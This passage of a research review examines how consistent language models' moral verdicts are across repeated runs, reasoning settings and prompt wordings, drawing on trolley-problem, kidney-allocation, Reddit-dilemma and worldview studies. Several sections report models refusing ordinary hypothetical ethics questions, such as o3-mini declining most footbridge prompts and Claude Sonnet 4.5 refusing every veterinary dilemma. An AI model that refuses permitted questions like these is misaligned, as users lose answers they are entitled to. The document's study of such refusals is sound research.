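The same control is necessary for any claim that reasoning changed a verdict. Suppose the resort guest's question gets a "yes" with probability p when the model answers directly and with probability q when it reasons. One run in each mode will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two direct runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two reasoning runs with probability 2q(1 − q). If we subtract the average of these last two from the first, nearly everything cancels:

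disagreement between modes − average disagreement within modes = (p − q)²

Suppose a model gives a particular verdict with probability p = 0.8 when it answers directly and q = 0.6 when it reasons first. An experimenter who asks once in each mode will see the verdict change 44% of the time, but most of that is run-to-run noise. Two direct runs would differ 32% of the time and two reasoning runs 48%. Their average is 40%, so the change of mode adds only 4 percentage points. Measuring noise in direct answers alone would make the effect appear to be 12 points, three times too large. Noise has to be measured in both modes because reasoning may change the amount of noise as well as the verdict.

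Taking a majority over several runs lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time, two single runs differ 32% of the time, two majorities of three differ 19%, and two majorities of nine differ 4%. A comparison of majorities therefore needs a floor measured from batches of the same size. The cleanest design has two batches in each mode, so the experimenter can compare direct with direct, reasoning with reasoning, and direct with reasoning.

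Batches of direct and reasoning runs should also alternate. Lin lists silent model updates among the causes of run-to-run variation, along with sampling and rounding. If all the direct runs came first and the company then updated the model, the update would look like an effect of reasoning. All this applies to graders tested at different levels of reasoning effort, too.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a model's answers can change when it is simply asked again. Eight models answered the same questionnaire ten times each. On average, a model disagreed with the other models 22% of the time and with itself 13% of the time. Self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If turning reasoning on or off changed 20% of DeepSeek's answers, that would be no more than we'd expect from asking again.

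Madur had no second batch in either mode, but the three runs allow a rough upper limit on the floor. If runs are independent and each gives a particular one of two verdicts with probability p, the chance that three runs are not unanimous is 3p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, this is 0.75, and the chance that two majorities of three disagree is 0.50, or two thirds as much. For any other p, the ratio is smaller. Repeating the test should therefore change fewer than five majority verdicts, on average, in a configuration with 7 split scenarios.

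By that standard, one changed verdict each for Claude and Gemini is not evidence of an effect. DeepSeek's eight changes and Qwen's nine probably exceed the floor. GPT-5.5's six may or may not exceed it, depending on how many of its scenarios were split.

The frameworks are harder still to interpret. Madur concludes that reasoning "more often re-labels the rationale than changes the verdict", and calls this a more robust observation. But the framework labels also varied more than the verdicts between runs in the same mode, and having six labels to choose from leaves more room for variation. We would therefore expect more framework changes than verdict changes even if reasoning had no effect on either.

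The same goes for the claim that reasoning makes judgments more even-handed. Madur gave the models ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in a person's background, such as nationality or occupation. With reasoning, the number of sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one in DeepSeek and from two to one in both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Madur calls this a substantial reduction and a reason to enable reasoning where fairness matters. But on ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek were each inconsistent on one more pair with reasoning than without it. Changes of one or two items in ten are too small to support a recommendation without a noise floor.

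### When reasoning moves answers to one side

A newer study, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), found much larger effects than Kour and colleagues did, and in the opposite direction. It used 285 short scenes in which a person or animal is in little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the choice is whether to lead the dog out or pick up the device first.

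Eight of the models Li and colleagues tested have an adjustable reasoning setting. Each model answered every scene four times at each setting, and they counted the scenes on which all four answers matched. This measure is demanding, because a model that picks the reader 90% of the time would give four matching answers on only 66% of scenes. The table compares the lowest and highest settings tested.

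| Model | Reasoning setting | Answers that put the living being first | Scenes with no switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | disabled → adaptive | 44% → 5% | 25% → 84% |
| dots3-note-prev | off → on | 32% → 18% | 30% → 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off → max | 14% → 7% | 65% → 90% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off → on | 47% → 28% | 31% → 54% |
| Kimi K3 | low → max | 17% → 5% | 65% → 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | low → max | 18% → 6% | 62% → 82% |
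| GPT-5.6 Sol | none → max | 31% → 3% | 92% → 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reduced → default | 7% → 8% | 88% → 85% |

Six of the eight models became much more consistent with more reasoning, and in all six the answers moved towards saving the object. In MiniMax, this shift can account for most of the gain in consistency, because it made "dog first" kinds of answers rare. If every scene had the same 44% chance of such an answer, four runs would all match 13% of the time. If the chance were 5%, they would all match 81% of the time. The observed match rate rose similarly, from 25% to 84%.

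A model's consistency score can stay the same while many of its answers reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent on 92% of scenes both with no reasoning and with maximum reasoning. But with no reasoning, it put the living being first in every answer on 77 scenes, and with maximum reasoning it did so on none. On at least 55 of those 77 scenes, it switched from one consistent answer to the opposite one.

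Unlike the consistency score, Krippendorff's alpha changes with reasoning. Calculated from the published rates, it was about 0.9 for Sol without reasoning and between 0.14 and 0.21 at maximum reasoning. Without reasoning, Sol reliably treated some scenes differently from others. At maximum reasoning, it saved the object almost every time, and its few exceptions were scattered across scenes where other runs gave a different answer.

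Reasoning steadies these answers but slightly unsettles the opinions in the IBM survey, plausibly because the scenes contain something to work out. Li and colleagues don't treat saving the object as the morally correct answer, but they kept a scene only if at least four of five reviewers agreed that the object faced the greater harm. All four people who later answered the scenes chose the object every time. In the Labrador scene, reasoning can bring out the fact that shallow water harms an e-book reader but not a dog. There is no comparable fact to find about whether political correctness has gone too far. This explanation is untested, and the difference could also come from the models, since Li and colleagues' are more than a year newer and have reasoning built in.

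Their experiments on the reasoning traces support one of the explanations that Kour and colleagues left untested, that the path of the reasoning changes the answer. They stopped Qwen3.5-27B partway through its reasoning, inserted one sentence, and let it continue. The model put the living being first 57% of the time after a neutral sentence, 86% after a sentence stating that living beings take priority over property, and 52% after a reminder of the physical facts. When they replaced such statements of principle that the model had written itself, the rate fell by 15 points. Runs of the same prompt will therefore differ if only some traces include the principle.

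Reasoning doesn't always favour the object, either. A separate test used eight scenes chosen because they often drew answers that put the living being first. Before choosing, the models had to state how much risk each side faced. When Qwen3.5-27B ranked the risks correctly, it put the living being first 23% of the time without reasoning and 58% with it. Perhaps more of the reasoning goes to principles once the facts are already in the conversation. Eight scenes are too few to be sure, but the reversal suggests that reasoning doesn't have a single effect, even on one model.

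Some of Qwen's inconsistency may also be measurement error. The answers were in free text, so two other models classified each answer by the option chosen. Their labels matched for 99% of answers from the models that Li and colleagues accessed through company APIs, but for only 84% of answers from the Qwen family. Further models and human reviewers settled the disagreements.

### Comparisons with ten or more runs

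Four runs can show that a model switches its answer, but not how often. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used ten runs. In its story, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them smokes, drinks heavily, takes drugs or eats badly. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered with reasoning on and off, in ten separate sessions for each version of the story. The temperature was 1, so the reasoning traces could vary between runs.

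Reasoning changed some models' positions by more than noise can explain. In five of the seven models, it raised the ratings of how responsible the patient was. The average rise was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale in Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With 80 sessions per mode, the difference between a model's two averages would have a standard error of only about 0.16, even if its ratings had a standard deviation of a whole point. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings barely changed. The decision about who should get the kidney changed little in either mode, as most models kept choosing to decide at random.

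Hosseini and colleagues also measured modal share, which is needed to compare stability. Over all 19 configurations, including five models tested in only one mode, the median modal share ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. They plot each configuration's modal share but don't analyse whether it rose or fell with reasoning on. They also asked the questions in each session one after another, with the earlier answers still visible, so a chance difference in the first rating could carry over to later ones.

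*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 on forced-choice questions, with 40 runs per item, and measured stability by how far the answers concentrated on one option. Higher effort made the model reason more often but did not make its answers more stable.

This is weaker evidence against an effect than it appears, because reasoning was optional for the model. It never reasoned at the two lowest levels, and did so in only 22% of runs at the highest. Suppose reasoning raises the share of the most common answer from 70% to 90%. If the model reasons in 22% of runs, the overall share rises only to about 74%, and that increase is smaller than the standard error on a single item, which is about 7 points with 40 runs. Looking only at the runs with a trace would not solve the problem, since the model may reason more often on the items where its answers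 vary most. A fair test needs a setting that makes the model reason every time. Setting the reasoning option explicitly did not achieve this in the Korean part of the same study, where Claude Opus 5 reasoned in only 68% of runs.

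## Classic dilemmas repeated up to a thousand times

If a model gives its most common answer in 70% of runs, the standard error of that figure is about 7 percentage points with 40 runs and about 1.4 with 1,000. The larger sample also picks up answers that the model gives once in a hundred runs. Repeating a question that many times is practical if a study asks very few questions, and several teams have chosen two of the best-known dilemmas in moral philosophy.

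In the *trolley problem*, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge dilemma*, a later variation by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

Pulling the lever and pushing the man both trade one life for five. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would usually approve of both. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights, can object that pushing uses the man as a means, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Most people favour pulling the lever but oppose pushing the man, according to *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023).

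Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Their prompts differed in wording, so the contradictions could have come from the wording or from chance. In an experiment, they then showed each participant one of the answers and analysed the responses of the 767 who correctly recalled the advice and its source. The advice swayed their judgments and reversed the majority view on the footbridge dilemma, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

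### GPT-4o and o1-mini

Research on people links utilitarian judgments with deliberate thought. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether a reasoning model would also lean utilitarian. They put each dilemma, in fixed wording, 1,000 times to each of two models from 2024: GPT-4o, an ordinary model, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

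The last column is calculated from their percentages, with each kind of response counted as a separate answer.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 33% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 80% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 31% |

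Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become decisively more utilitarian. They also suggested that o1-mini uses some of its extra processing to produce more stable answers. The trolley problem results fit that suggestion, with agreement three times as high for o1-mini as for GPT-4o. But on the footbridge problem, o1-mini was much less stable than GPT-4o. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not varied the prompt to test consistency.

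### Four wordings and two opposite patterns

Himmelreich repeated the experiment on March 5, 2026, with the same version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich replaced it with two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and added GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to pulling the lever in 99.2% of 1,000 runs, the same rate as o1-mini. A model therefore doesn't need reasoning to give a stable utilitarian answer. In the footbridge case, o3-mini answered yes in 3.4% of runs and o3 in 10.2%, far below o1-mini's 40.1%, and both refused in more than half of their runs.

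On March 14, Himmelreich ran each model 100 times on each of several wordings. Four of them covered both dilemmas:

- The *original* prompt was the one that Pfeffer and colleagues had used.
- The *reversed* prompt asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No".
- The *described* prompt told the story in full instead of naming the dilemma.
- The *neutral* prompt asked whether the act is morally permissible instead of "Should I" do it.

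The table gives the most common response and its modal share, followed by the pairwise agreement in brackets, calculated from the counts in the paper's supplement. "Unclear" means the model discussed the dilemma without committing to an answer.

| Model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trolley** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | unclear 48% (0.32) | unclear 47% (0.32) | yes 100% (1.00) | yes 99% (0.98) |
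| GPT-4o-mini | yes 100% (1.00) | yes 88% (0.79) | yes 100% (1.00) | yes 100% (1.00) |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | yes 100% (1.00) | yes 100% (1.00) | yes 100% (1.00) | yes 100% (1.00) |
| o3 (reasoning) | yes 86% (0.75) | yes 94% (0.89) | yes 94% (0.89) | yes 97% (0.94) |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | no 97% (0.94) | no 100% (1.00) | no 100% (1.00) | no 100% (1.00) |
| GPT-4o-mini | no 93% (0.87) | no 100% (1.00) | no 100% (1.00) | yes 92% (0.85) |
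| o3-mini (reasoning) | refusal 86% (0.75) | refusal 52% (0.48) | yes 71% (0.58) | yes 53% (0.50) |
| o3 (reasoning) | refusal 55% (0.46) | no 66% (0.51) | yes 43% (0.34) | no 88% (0.78) |

On the trolley problem, the reasoning models answered yes in 86% to 100% of runs under every wording, while GPT-4o's share of yes answers rose from 14% under the original wording to 100% when the prompt described the scene. On the footbridge problem, the reasoning models were less consistent than the models without reasoning. Averaged over the four wordings, two runs of the same model agreed 55% of the time with reasoning and 96% without. When the prompt described the footbridge in full, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered no in all 200 runs, while o3-mini split 71 to 29 in favour of pushing and o3 gave 43 yeses, 27 noes and 30 refusals.

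The toy model of weighing considerations would produce this pattern if nearly every consideration that can appear in a reasoning trace favours pulling the lever, while in the footbridge case traces that begin differently reach opposite verdicts. This remains a guess, because Himmelreich had no access to the traces of o3 or o3-mini.

*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) repeated 41 dilemmas, 25 times each with the reasoning model o3-mini and 25 to 100 times at each temperature with the older GPT-4. In one, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy one for her organs. With no instruction about which moral principle to follow, GPT-4 consistently chose to operate, while o3-mini declined in 72% of its 25 runs. Here too o3-mini was less stable than GPT-4, but it was also less utilitarian, which complicates the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

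Stable answers can also depend on which option the question labels "yes". Himmelreich asked the models whether the user should *not* pull the lever, with "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever" as the options. The reasoning model o3-mini switched to "no" in all 100 runs, so it still advised pulling the lever. GPT-4o-mini still said "yes" in 91 of 100 runs, which reversed its advice. It didn't say "yes" to everything, though, since it usually rejected pushing the man.

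### Differences other than reasoning

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, unlike tests that switch it on and off within one model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both answer without reasoning first, yet on the neutral footbridge question one answered no in every run and the other answered yes in 92% of runs. That gap is wider than any between a reasoning model and GPT-4o in the footbridge results. The models Himmelreich tested all came from one company and date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. These dilemmas are also famous, so a model may partly be repeating a standard answer from its training text.

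A much larger experiment on newer models offers a simple account of why one model can be steady on the lever and divided on the bridge. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million responses to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all at temperature 1. Each model rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, and the difference between the ratings gave a position θ between −1 and 1. Leaving out the effects of wording, Huang's formula for the chance that the model endorses the cost-benefit option in a forced choice is

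P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

where s measures how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as θ changes. Suppose s is 0.3. At θ = 0.9 the model endorses the option 95% of the time, and at θ = 0.1 only 58% of the time. If s falls to 0.03, the second figure rises to 97%. A model can therefore look unstable because a dilemma is close to its own tipping point or because its s is large, and repeated runs of a single dilemma can't distinguish the two.

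Huang's fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 (Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning) to 0.95. In a separate check on an open model, reasoning roughly halved s. A smaller s would make answers steadier on most dilemmas, but at θ = 0 the formula gives 50% for any s.

### Refusals that look like indecision

On March 5, GPT-4o answered the trolley prompt with 303 yeses, 207 noes and 490 responses that were neither. Some of the 490 were curt apologies. Others opened with an apology and went on to discuss the ethics at length. Following Pfeffer and colleagues, Himmelreich counted the long ones as engagement without a clear answer, but also tried a stricter rule that counted them as refusals. The choice of rule changes how stable the same 1,000 responses appear:

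| Treatment of the 490 responses | Most common response | Modal share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 unclear, 137 refusals | unclear | 35% | 28% |
| 54 unclear, 436 refusals | refusal | 44% | 33% |
| One category for all | neither | 49% | 37% |
| Left out | yes | 59% | 52% |

A refusal need not reflect any doubt about the dilemma. Let e be the chance that a model gives a yes or no at all, and p the chance of "yes" when it does. If all other responses count as one category, two runs agree with probability

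(1 − e)² + e²[p² + (1 − p)²]

A model that refuses half the time (e = 0.5) and otherwise always answers yes (p = 1) has an overall agreement of 0.5. So does a model that always answers and picks yes or no by a coin flip. Readers can't distinguish the two models if a study reports only overall agreement.

On the trolley problem, nearly all of o3's variation came from whether it answered. Across the four wordings in the table, it gave 371 yeses, one no, and 28 responses that were neither. On the described footbridge, the verdicts themselves varied. Excluding refusals, o3 gave 43 yeses and 27 noes, and o3-mini split 71 to 29 without refusing once.

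GPT-4o on the trolley problem is harder to classify. Himmelreich attributes its low yes rate to safety refusals triggered by the advice-seeking phrase "Should I". But GPT-4o said yes every time when the prompt described the dilemma and also asked "Should I pull the lever?", so the phrase alone isn't enough to trigger refusals. When the prompt named the problem and asked "Should you pull the lever?", the refusals disappeared, but the answers split into 38 yeses, 59 noes and 3 unclear responses. Refusals therefore explain much of GPT-4o's instability on the original prompt, but the model also seems to have no fixed answer when the prompt only names the dilemma.

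Dropping refusals from the analysis can mislead, because the remaining answers may not be typical of the model. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini answered only 14 times in 100, with 12 answers against pushing and 2 in favour. However, it favoured pushing when the prompt described the scene.

Counting refusals as decisions not to act can make a model look more consistent than it was. When Engel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the footbridge dilemma without a moral instruction, it declined to choose in 50% of runs and chose not to push in 44%. Their main analysis counted abstentions as decisions not to intervene, which raises the share of the most common answer from 50% to about 94%. These percentages combine runs at three temperatures, so some of the variation may come from the temperature setting.

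Newer models seldom avoid such questions when they can answer in their own words. In Huang's experiment, 97.5% of 23,035 free-text responses contained a decision that two other models could both identify. The remaining refusals can be perfectly stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of the more than 6,000 requests it received about two veterinary dilemmas, while GPT-5.6 Luna answered every request it received about them.

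### Drift under a fixed model version

Himmelreich's two sessions used the same version of GPT-4o and included the same trolley prompt. The model answered yes 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time on March 14. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand repetitions of the experiment.

The clearest change was that the model answered less often, giving a yes or no in 51% of runs on the first date and 31% on the second. Among those answers, the share of yeses fell from 59% to 45%, but the second figure rests on only 31 answers, so that drop could be chance. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters or to other software around the model. OpenAI returns a code with each response, the system fingerprint, that can reveal such changes, but Himmelreich did not record it.

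In the first session, the yes rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the runs. This was oddly steady, since independent batches of 250 would typically vary by about three points. The drift can't explain GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 100% between wordings, because Himmelreich tested all the wordings on March 14. But it does make comparisons across studies less certain. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% yeses with the same model version and prompt.

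Someone who asked once on each date would have had almost no chance of noticing the 16-point fall in the yes rate, which only large batches of runs could reveal. Two runs from March 5 gave the same kind of response 28% of the time, two from March 14 did so 32% of the time, and one from each date matched 28% of the time. The fall barely added to the disagreement already present between runs from the same date.

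Huang's repeat tests show the reverse, with individual answers varying while the overall distribution stays nearly the same. Huang resent the same prompts to three models days to weeks later, with reasoning off or at the lowest setting. Among pairs where both responses were readable, the answers matched 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model's average position moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so Luna's mismatches look like run-to-run variation rather than drift. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6's response to the order of the options did change over seven weeks, although the model's name stayed the same.

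Continuous monitoring can catch such changes but has an ongoing cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a newer service that compares models with an earlier baseline every few hours and publishes the changes it detects. For a single study, rerunning the original prompt at the end is a cheaper safeguard. Himmelreich discovered GPT-4o's shift this way by accident, because the test of new wordings included the old one.

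## Repeated surveys of models and of people

A thousand runs of the footbridge dilemma give a precise figure for that dilemma only. To find out which kinds of question get unstable answers, researchers have to test many questions, usually running each one between three and thirty times.

### Clear and ambiguous cases

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi, Feder and Blei, 2023) was an early survey of this kind. Its question set, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios in which one action is plainly better, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian on the road, and 680 in which neither is, such as whether to tell a white lie. The team put each scenario to 28 models in several wordings and estimated how likely each model was to choose each action. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases. In the ambiguous cases, most were uncertain, but some had clear preferences,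 and the closed commercial models tended to agree with one another.

Some models were uncertain even in the clear cases, because their answers depended on the wording. The estimates combine several wordings, so "uncertainty" on MoralChoice can include run-to-run variation and sensitivity to wording. The survey predates models trained to reason, so it covers only direct answers. Researchers still use the scenarios, for instance to test models trained on other dilemmas.

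### Everyday conflicts, three runs each

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four ordinary models, run at a temperature of 0.4, gave a verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

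Each of the four models judged every original post three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts in 11 ways, and each model judged each version once. Surface edits removed a sentence or altered an irrelevant detail such as the weather. Point-of-view changes retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's phrasing. A verdict counted as changed if it differed from the majority verdict in the three runs on the original post.

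| Model | Posts where three runs did not all match | Chance that one more run departs from the majority | Changed by surface edits | Changed by point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column of figures as their noise floor, and conclude that surface edits, which changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, fall within it. That floor is too high. It counts every post on which any of three runs differed, which happens more often than a single new run departing from the majority. If two verdicts are in play and one of them has probability p, three runs fail to match with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run departs from the majority of the first three with probability

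p(1 − p)[1 + 4p(1 − p)]

which is between a third and two thirds as large. The second column of figures applies that range. Surface edits exceed it for every model except DeepSeek, so they probably do change a few verdicts.

Shifting the point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts on average, far above the floor by either calculation. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and the milder first-person rewrite changed 21.3%. The instructions to the models also differed by format, and may account for part of the effect.

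Verdicts were unstable mostly on posts where blame was shared or absent. Rewriting a post changed the verdict 8.9% of the time when the model had originally blamed only the other party, and 54.0% of the time when it had blamed no one. The paper also gives 30.2% for the no-blame category, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both figures are higher than 8.9%. In one no-blame post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three of the four blamed him when the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

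### Does ambiguity predict instability?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model 15 times on 200 of the posts. They measured the entropy of the verdicts from runs 2 to 15, rescaled so that 1 means an even spread over all five verdicts. Higher entropy predicted that rewriting the posts would more often move the verdict away from run 1, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main text, though the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. In their fitted curves, rewriting changed 15% to 25% of verdicts at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. They take this to mean that small changes in presentation tip the ambiguous cases.

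Asking again with the same wording would also change the verdict on many of the ambiguous posts. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about nine to five between two verdicts. Two runs of an unaltered post with that split would differ 46% of the time, which is the middle of the range they found after rewriting. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would differ only about 3% of the time, well short of 15%. So rewriting had little effect that we can distinguish from noise on the ambiguous posts, but it raised the rate of differing verdicts by perhaps 12 to 22 percentage points on the posts that the model answered consistently. This calculation is rough because fourteen runs give only a loose estimate of each split. If it is roughly right, the wording of a question has its clearest effect on the answers that a model gives consistently.

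Entropy measures run-to-run instability, so using it to identify ambiguous questions can't show that ambiguity causes instability. A fair test needs a separate measure of ambiguity, such as the MoralChoice labels, which people assigned before any model answered.

Reasoning traces offer another, partly separate measure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 original and rewritten posts to four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) under three prompt formats. Three of these models have readable traces, and 45.8% of the traces contained some rechecking of the conclusion. When one model rechecked on a given post, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that the post triggers rechecking, rather than a habit of the model. On posts where the models rechecked under all three formats, the verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared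 with 76.2% on posts where they never rechecked. Rechecking could unsettle a verdict, but the simpler explanation is that hard posts cause both the rechecking and the disagreement between formats.

These results don't show whether reasoning makes verdicts on everyday conflicts more stable. In the format test, the reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, a little less than the 22% to 28% for the non-reasoning models. But the two groups consist mostly of different models, and the repeated runs covered only the non-reasoning ones.

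The closest thing to a comparison within one model is a test in which the ordinary models explained themselves before giving a verdict instead of after. This changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 unaltered posts, while moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, with the order of reasoning and verdict unchanged, changed 22.5%. The noise floor is also probably higher for these posts than for the full set, because the sample drew equally from four verdict categories and so included more unstable posts. Explaining first may well have changed some verdicts, but this test can't separate that from the effect of any format change.

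### Ratings and worldviews

The kidney-allocation survey by Hosseini and colleagues used ten runs per question. Asked on a five-point scale whether a patient is responsible for a harmful habit such as smoking, the median configuration gave its most common rating 84% of the time, the highest median for any question in the survey. The lowest was 63%, on nearly the same question, but with a seven-point scale and a story that also varied what the patient knew about the risks. Some of the difference reflects the finer scale, which gives a model more neighbouring ratings to choose from.

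Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 20% for five options and 14% for seven, which are the probabilities of picking any particular option. The most common of ten random answers has a larger share on average, about 38% with five options and 32% with seven. The models are still clearly steadier than chance, though by less than the paper implies.

The most repeatable answer in the survey was "decide randomly". Models chose it in 82.6% of trials about who should get a kidney, and most configurations chose it almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose it in every kidney and lung-cancer trial but gave the treatment to the non-smoker in 85% of hip-surgery trials, so ten matching answers about one case were a poor guide to its answers about another.

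*Worldviews in Large Language Models* used a broader questionnaire, with 42 questions on matters such as free will, human nature and the source of morality, and 119 possible positions among them. The eight models disagreed with themselves 13% of the time and with each other 22% of the time. They were unanimous in every run on 53 of the positions, and split mainly on a few topics, including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge.

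Only about 9 of the 22 points reflect real differences between the models, by the same subtraction used earlier for changes of mode. The other 13 are the disagreement we would expect between runs of the same model. That figure is probably inflated, because the order of the options changed with every call and some answers changed with it. Some questions also allowed several choices, and adding or dropping one counted as a different answer.

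A second questionnaire in the same study asked for ratings of how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is. Rewording did little harm here, as the models' average scores on the original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.99. A version of Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text varied more between runs than the version trained to be an assistant.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found something similar in five families of small models. They sampled ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and ranked values, such as honesty or privacy, by how early each appeared in the arguments. The rankings matched better across samples after assistant training, and better for everyday dilemmas than for public issues such as crime and automation. They infer that models are more settled about everyday morality. However, the everyday set had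 1,360 dilemmas and the public set only 63 questions, and a ranking averaged over so few questions will be noisier even if the model is equally settled about both.

### Being persuaded

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models to play someone who had posted an opinion on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and to judge whether a reply had changed their view. The replies came in 3,016 pairs, each with one that had persuaded the real poster and one that had not. The team ran the experiment three times at a temperature of 0.1 and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected score similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

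| Model | Fleiss' kappa | Lowest agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.89 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.88 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 92.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.74 | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.44 | 71.0% |

Gemini has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because it accepted about 80% of all replies, and answers that lopsided often match by chance. MiniMax gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 58.5% of replies, despite a temperature that should allow little variation.

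The three least stable models are among the newest in the test, and all three can reason before they answer. The test can't show whether reasoning made them less stable, because Chen and colleagues don't state which models reasoned, and no model was tested both with and without reasoning. Other differences between the models could explain the result just as easily. Stability also didn't go with accuracy, since GPT-4o-mini was the most stable model and agreed least with the real posters.

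Changing the point of view also affected some models' judgments. When the task changed from playing the poster to predicting the poster's reaction, Gemini gave the same judgment only 41% of the time, compared with at least 96% when the same prompt was repeated. GLM-4.7 gave the same judgment 90% of the time, which was no less often than when its prompt was repeated. Without those repeats, an experimenter might have attributed GLM-4.7's 10% of changed judgments to the change of perspective.

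### Claims about the model's own experience

In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (Balani and Panda, 2026), a Gemini model's answers varied most when it described its own experience. Balani and Panda asked the model twelve questions, 30 times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Four were about its subjective experience, four were philosophical, such as whether free will exists, and four had checkable answers, such as a proof that the square root of two is irrational.

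A language model reduced each response to a core claim, and another program turned the claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Instability was one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, so 0 means every claim was the same. It averaged 0.343 for questions about experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions and 0.105 for checkable questions.

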